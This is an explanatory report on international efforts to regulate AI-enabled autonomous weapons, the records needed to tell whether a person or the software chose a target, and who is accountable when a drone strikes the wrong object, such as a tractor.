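Ukraine is also a party to the protocol, so it must review its new weapons. The conditions it has described for Avengers Labs cover who may train on the data, not weapons review. Danylo Tsvyok, a senior official, said in an interview that a human should make the final decision, but his statement does not have the force of a regulation.

Diplomats have argued for 13 years about an international rule. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

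On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements that a future instrument could contain, without deciding its legal form, as Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports. Critics say that the United States and Russia watered the text down at the last moment. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays the account of three people who spoke to The Washington Post. In about 15 hours of closed talks, the two delegations removed:

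- a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a clause on taking ethical considerations into account
- a requirement that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike

Each delegation brought about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries brought, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* (2026). Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that weak rules could lead to more civilian deaths and less accountability.

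Weapons reviewers have to establish a weapon's predictability and reliability, and the deleted wording would have made national reviews easier to compare by setting a common requirement. Its opponents can argue that no weapon is perfectly predictable and that existing law already bans indiscriminate ones. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling the text a clear pathway to negotiations on a treaty, despite their criticisms of it.

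The parties did not do that. Before their November conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's procedural objections also delayed the talks and forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

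On 21 November the parties agreed to develop rules over the next two years but did not decide whether these will be legally binding. Britain joined the consensus, although it had previously considered existing law sufficient. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that participants will examine how existing law applies, whether it needs developing and what legal form the new instrument should take. A binding protocol is one option.

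Some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. Supporters of binding rules negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way. Such a treaty could be stricter and might come sooner, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia would almost certainly stay out. The treaty could still matter for the British competition if Britain joined, because British companies would have to build to its standard.

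### Which records show who chose the target

After a strike on the wrong object, investigators need to know whether a person or the software chose the target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often does not show which. The army's records might, but they are divided among several parties.

| Record | What it can show | Who would normally hold it |
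| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission settings | The area, time limit and target classes that a person set before launch | The unit |
| Operator's log and screen recording | What the operator saw and approved, and when | The unit |
| The drone's own log | What the software marked, with what score, and what it followed at the end | The drone |
| Video and messages from other drones | The scene from another angle, and any exchange of targets | The unit, if the link worked |
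| Model version, threshold and test report | What the software was supposed to be able to do | The developer and the army |
| Training frames and labels | Whether an annotator had taught the model the mistake | Ukraine's defence ministry, for Avengers Labs |

The operator's log alone can mislead. Consider this invented sequence:

1. At 10:02:10 an operator approves object 14, a howitzer.
2. At 10:02:40 jamming cuts the link.
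3. At 10:02:55 smoke hides the howitzer, and the software loses object 14.
4. At 10:03:05 the software marks a tractor as artillery, numbers it object 15 and attacks it.

The unit's records contain a human approval and a strike about a minute later, so it looks as though the operator chose the target and the drone missed. Only the drone's log records the switch from 14 to 15, and the explosion destroys that log. If the link had been good enough to transmit the log, the operator could often have used it to stop the attack.

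Outsiders have even less information. The software that identifies targets is a military secret, and an enemy has no reason to share it. Ukrainian specialists could read the list of targets in the Zaporizhzhia drones only because some had failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. A more careful developer would have encrypted them, and the American directive requires protection against tampering. The directive also requires technology and data that "relevant personnel" can audit, but those are the military's own staff, not the families of the dead. Additional Protocol I created an international fact-finding commission, but it can investigate only with the consent of the states involved, and Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019.

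An army could preserve much of the evidence before take-off by storing the exact model, threshold and mission settings and depositing a digital fingerprint of them with an independent body. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters a file, so nobody could later substitute a better model or a smaller target area undetected. After an error, investigators could run the stored model on pictures of the scene. If it repeatedly marked a tractor as artillery, for example, they would have a likely cause, though not proof of what happened on that flight. Storing the files and fingerprint costs almost nothing, whereas a recorder that survives the explosion would add weight and expense to every drone.

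### Who answers for the tractor

Suppose the tractor's driver dies. The annotators labelled tractors like his as artillery, but they saw only blurred thermal pictures and never knew what the labels were for. The company trained its model on those labels but could not inspect them. The commander relied on a test report that gave the model's precision as 89% but left out that the tests took place near the trenches. The operator approved a strike on a real howitzer. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. None of these people meant to kill a farmer or knew that the drone would. Cases like this can leave no one responsible, which is one reason Human Rights Watch and its partners warn of an erosion of accountability.

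Governments say that the commander remains answerable. An official told NOTUS that the Pentagon considers the operator and the chain of command responsible, not the software. The UN likewise holds that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

The reply is convincing when the commander knew the risk. If the report included the 7% precision for towns and she sent the drones into one anyway, she made the decisive choice, and the software performed as the tests predicted. The reply is much weaker if the report omitted that figure. She may still have to explain the attack and accept blame for not asking more questions, but punishing her for something others failed to tell her would not correct the labels or the report.

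Much of the gap therefore depends on paperwork completed before the attack. Someone at Ukraine's ministry could sign for the labels, the company for the test results, the reviewer for the permitted places and the commander for the mission area. An investigator could then ask each of them what they knew. The House of Representatives' draft of the 2027 defence bill covered part of this by requiring procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force, as Basumallik and colleagues report. But the draft concentrated on commanders and operators, whereas the tractor error began with the labels.

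Even with perfect paperwork, there would be some deaths for which nobody deserves punishment, as there already are when soldiers make honest mistakes. But unlike one soldier's mistaking a tractor for a gun, a model's error is shared by every drone that carries the same version, so after one wrong strike an army has to decide quickly whether to ground the rest.

That requires someone to monitor the system. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published answers from officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300. According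 to a legal summary on Mondaq, the June memorandum also directs agencies to use contracts to prevent companies from disabling or materially modifying an AI system the agencies use. This protects an army from a supplier that switches off its weapons during a war. It also means a company that discovers the tractor error can warn the army but can't stop the drones itself.
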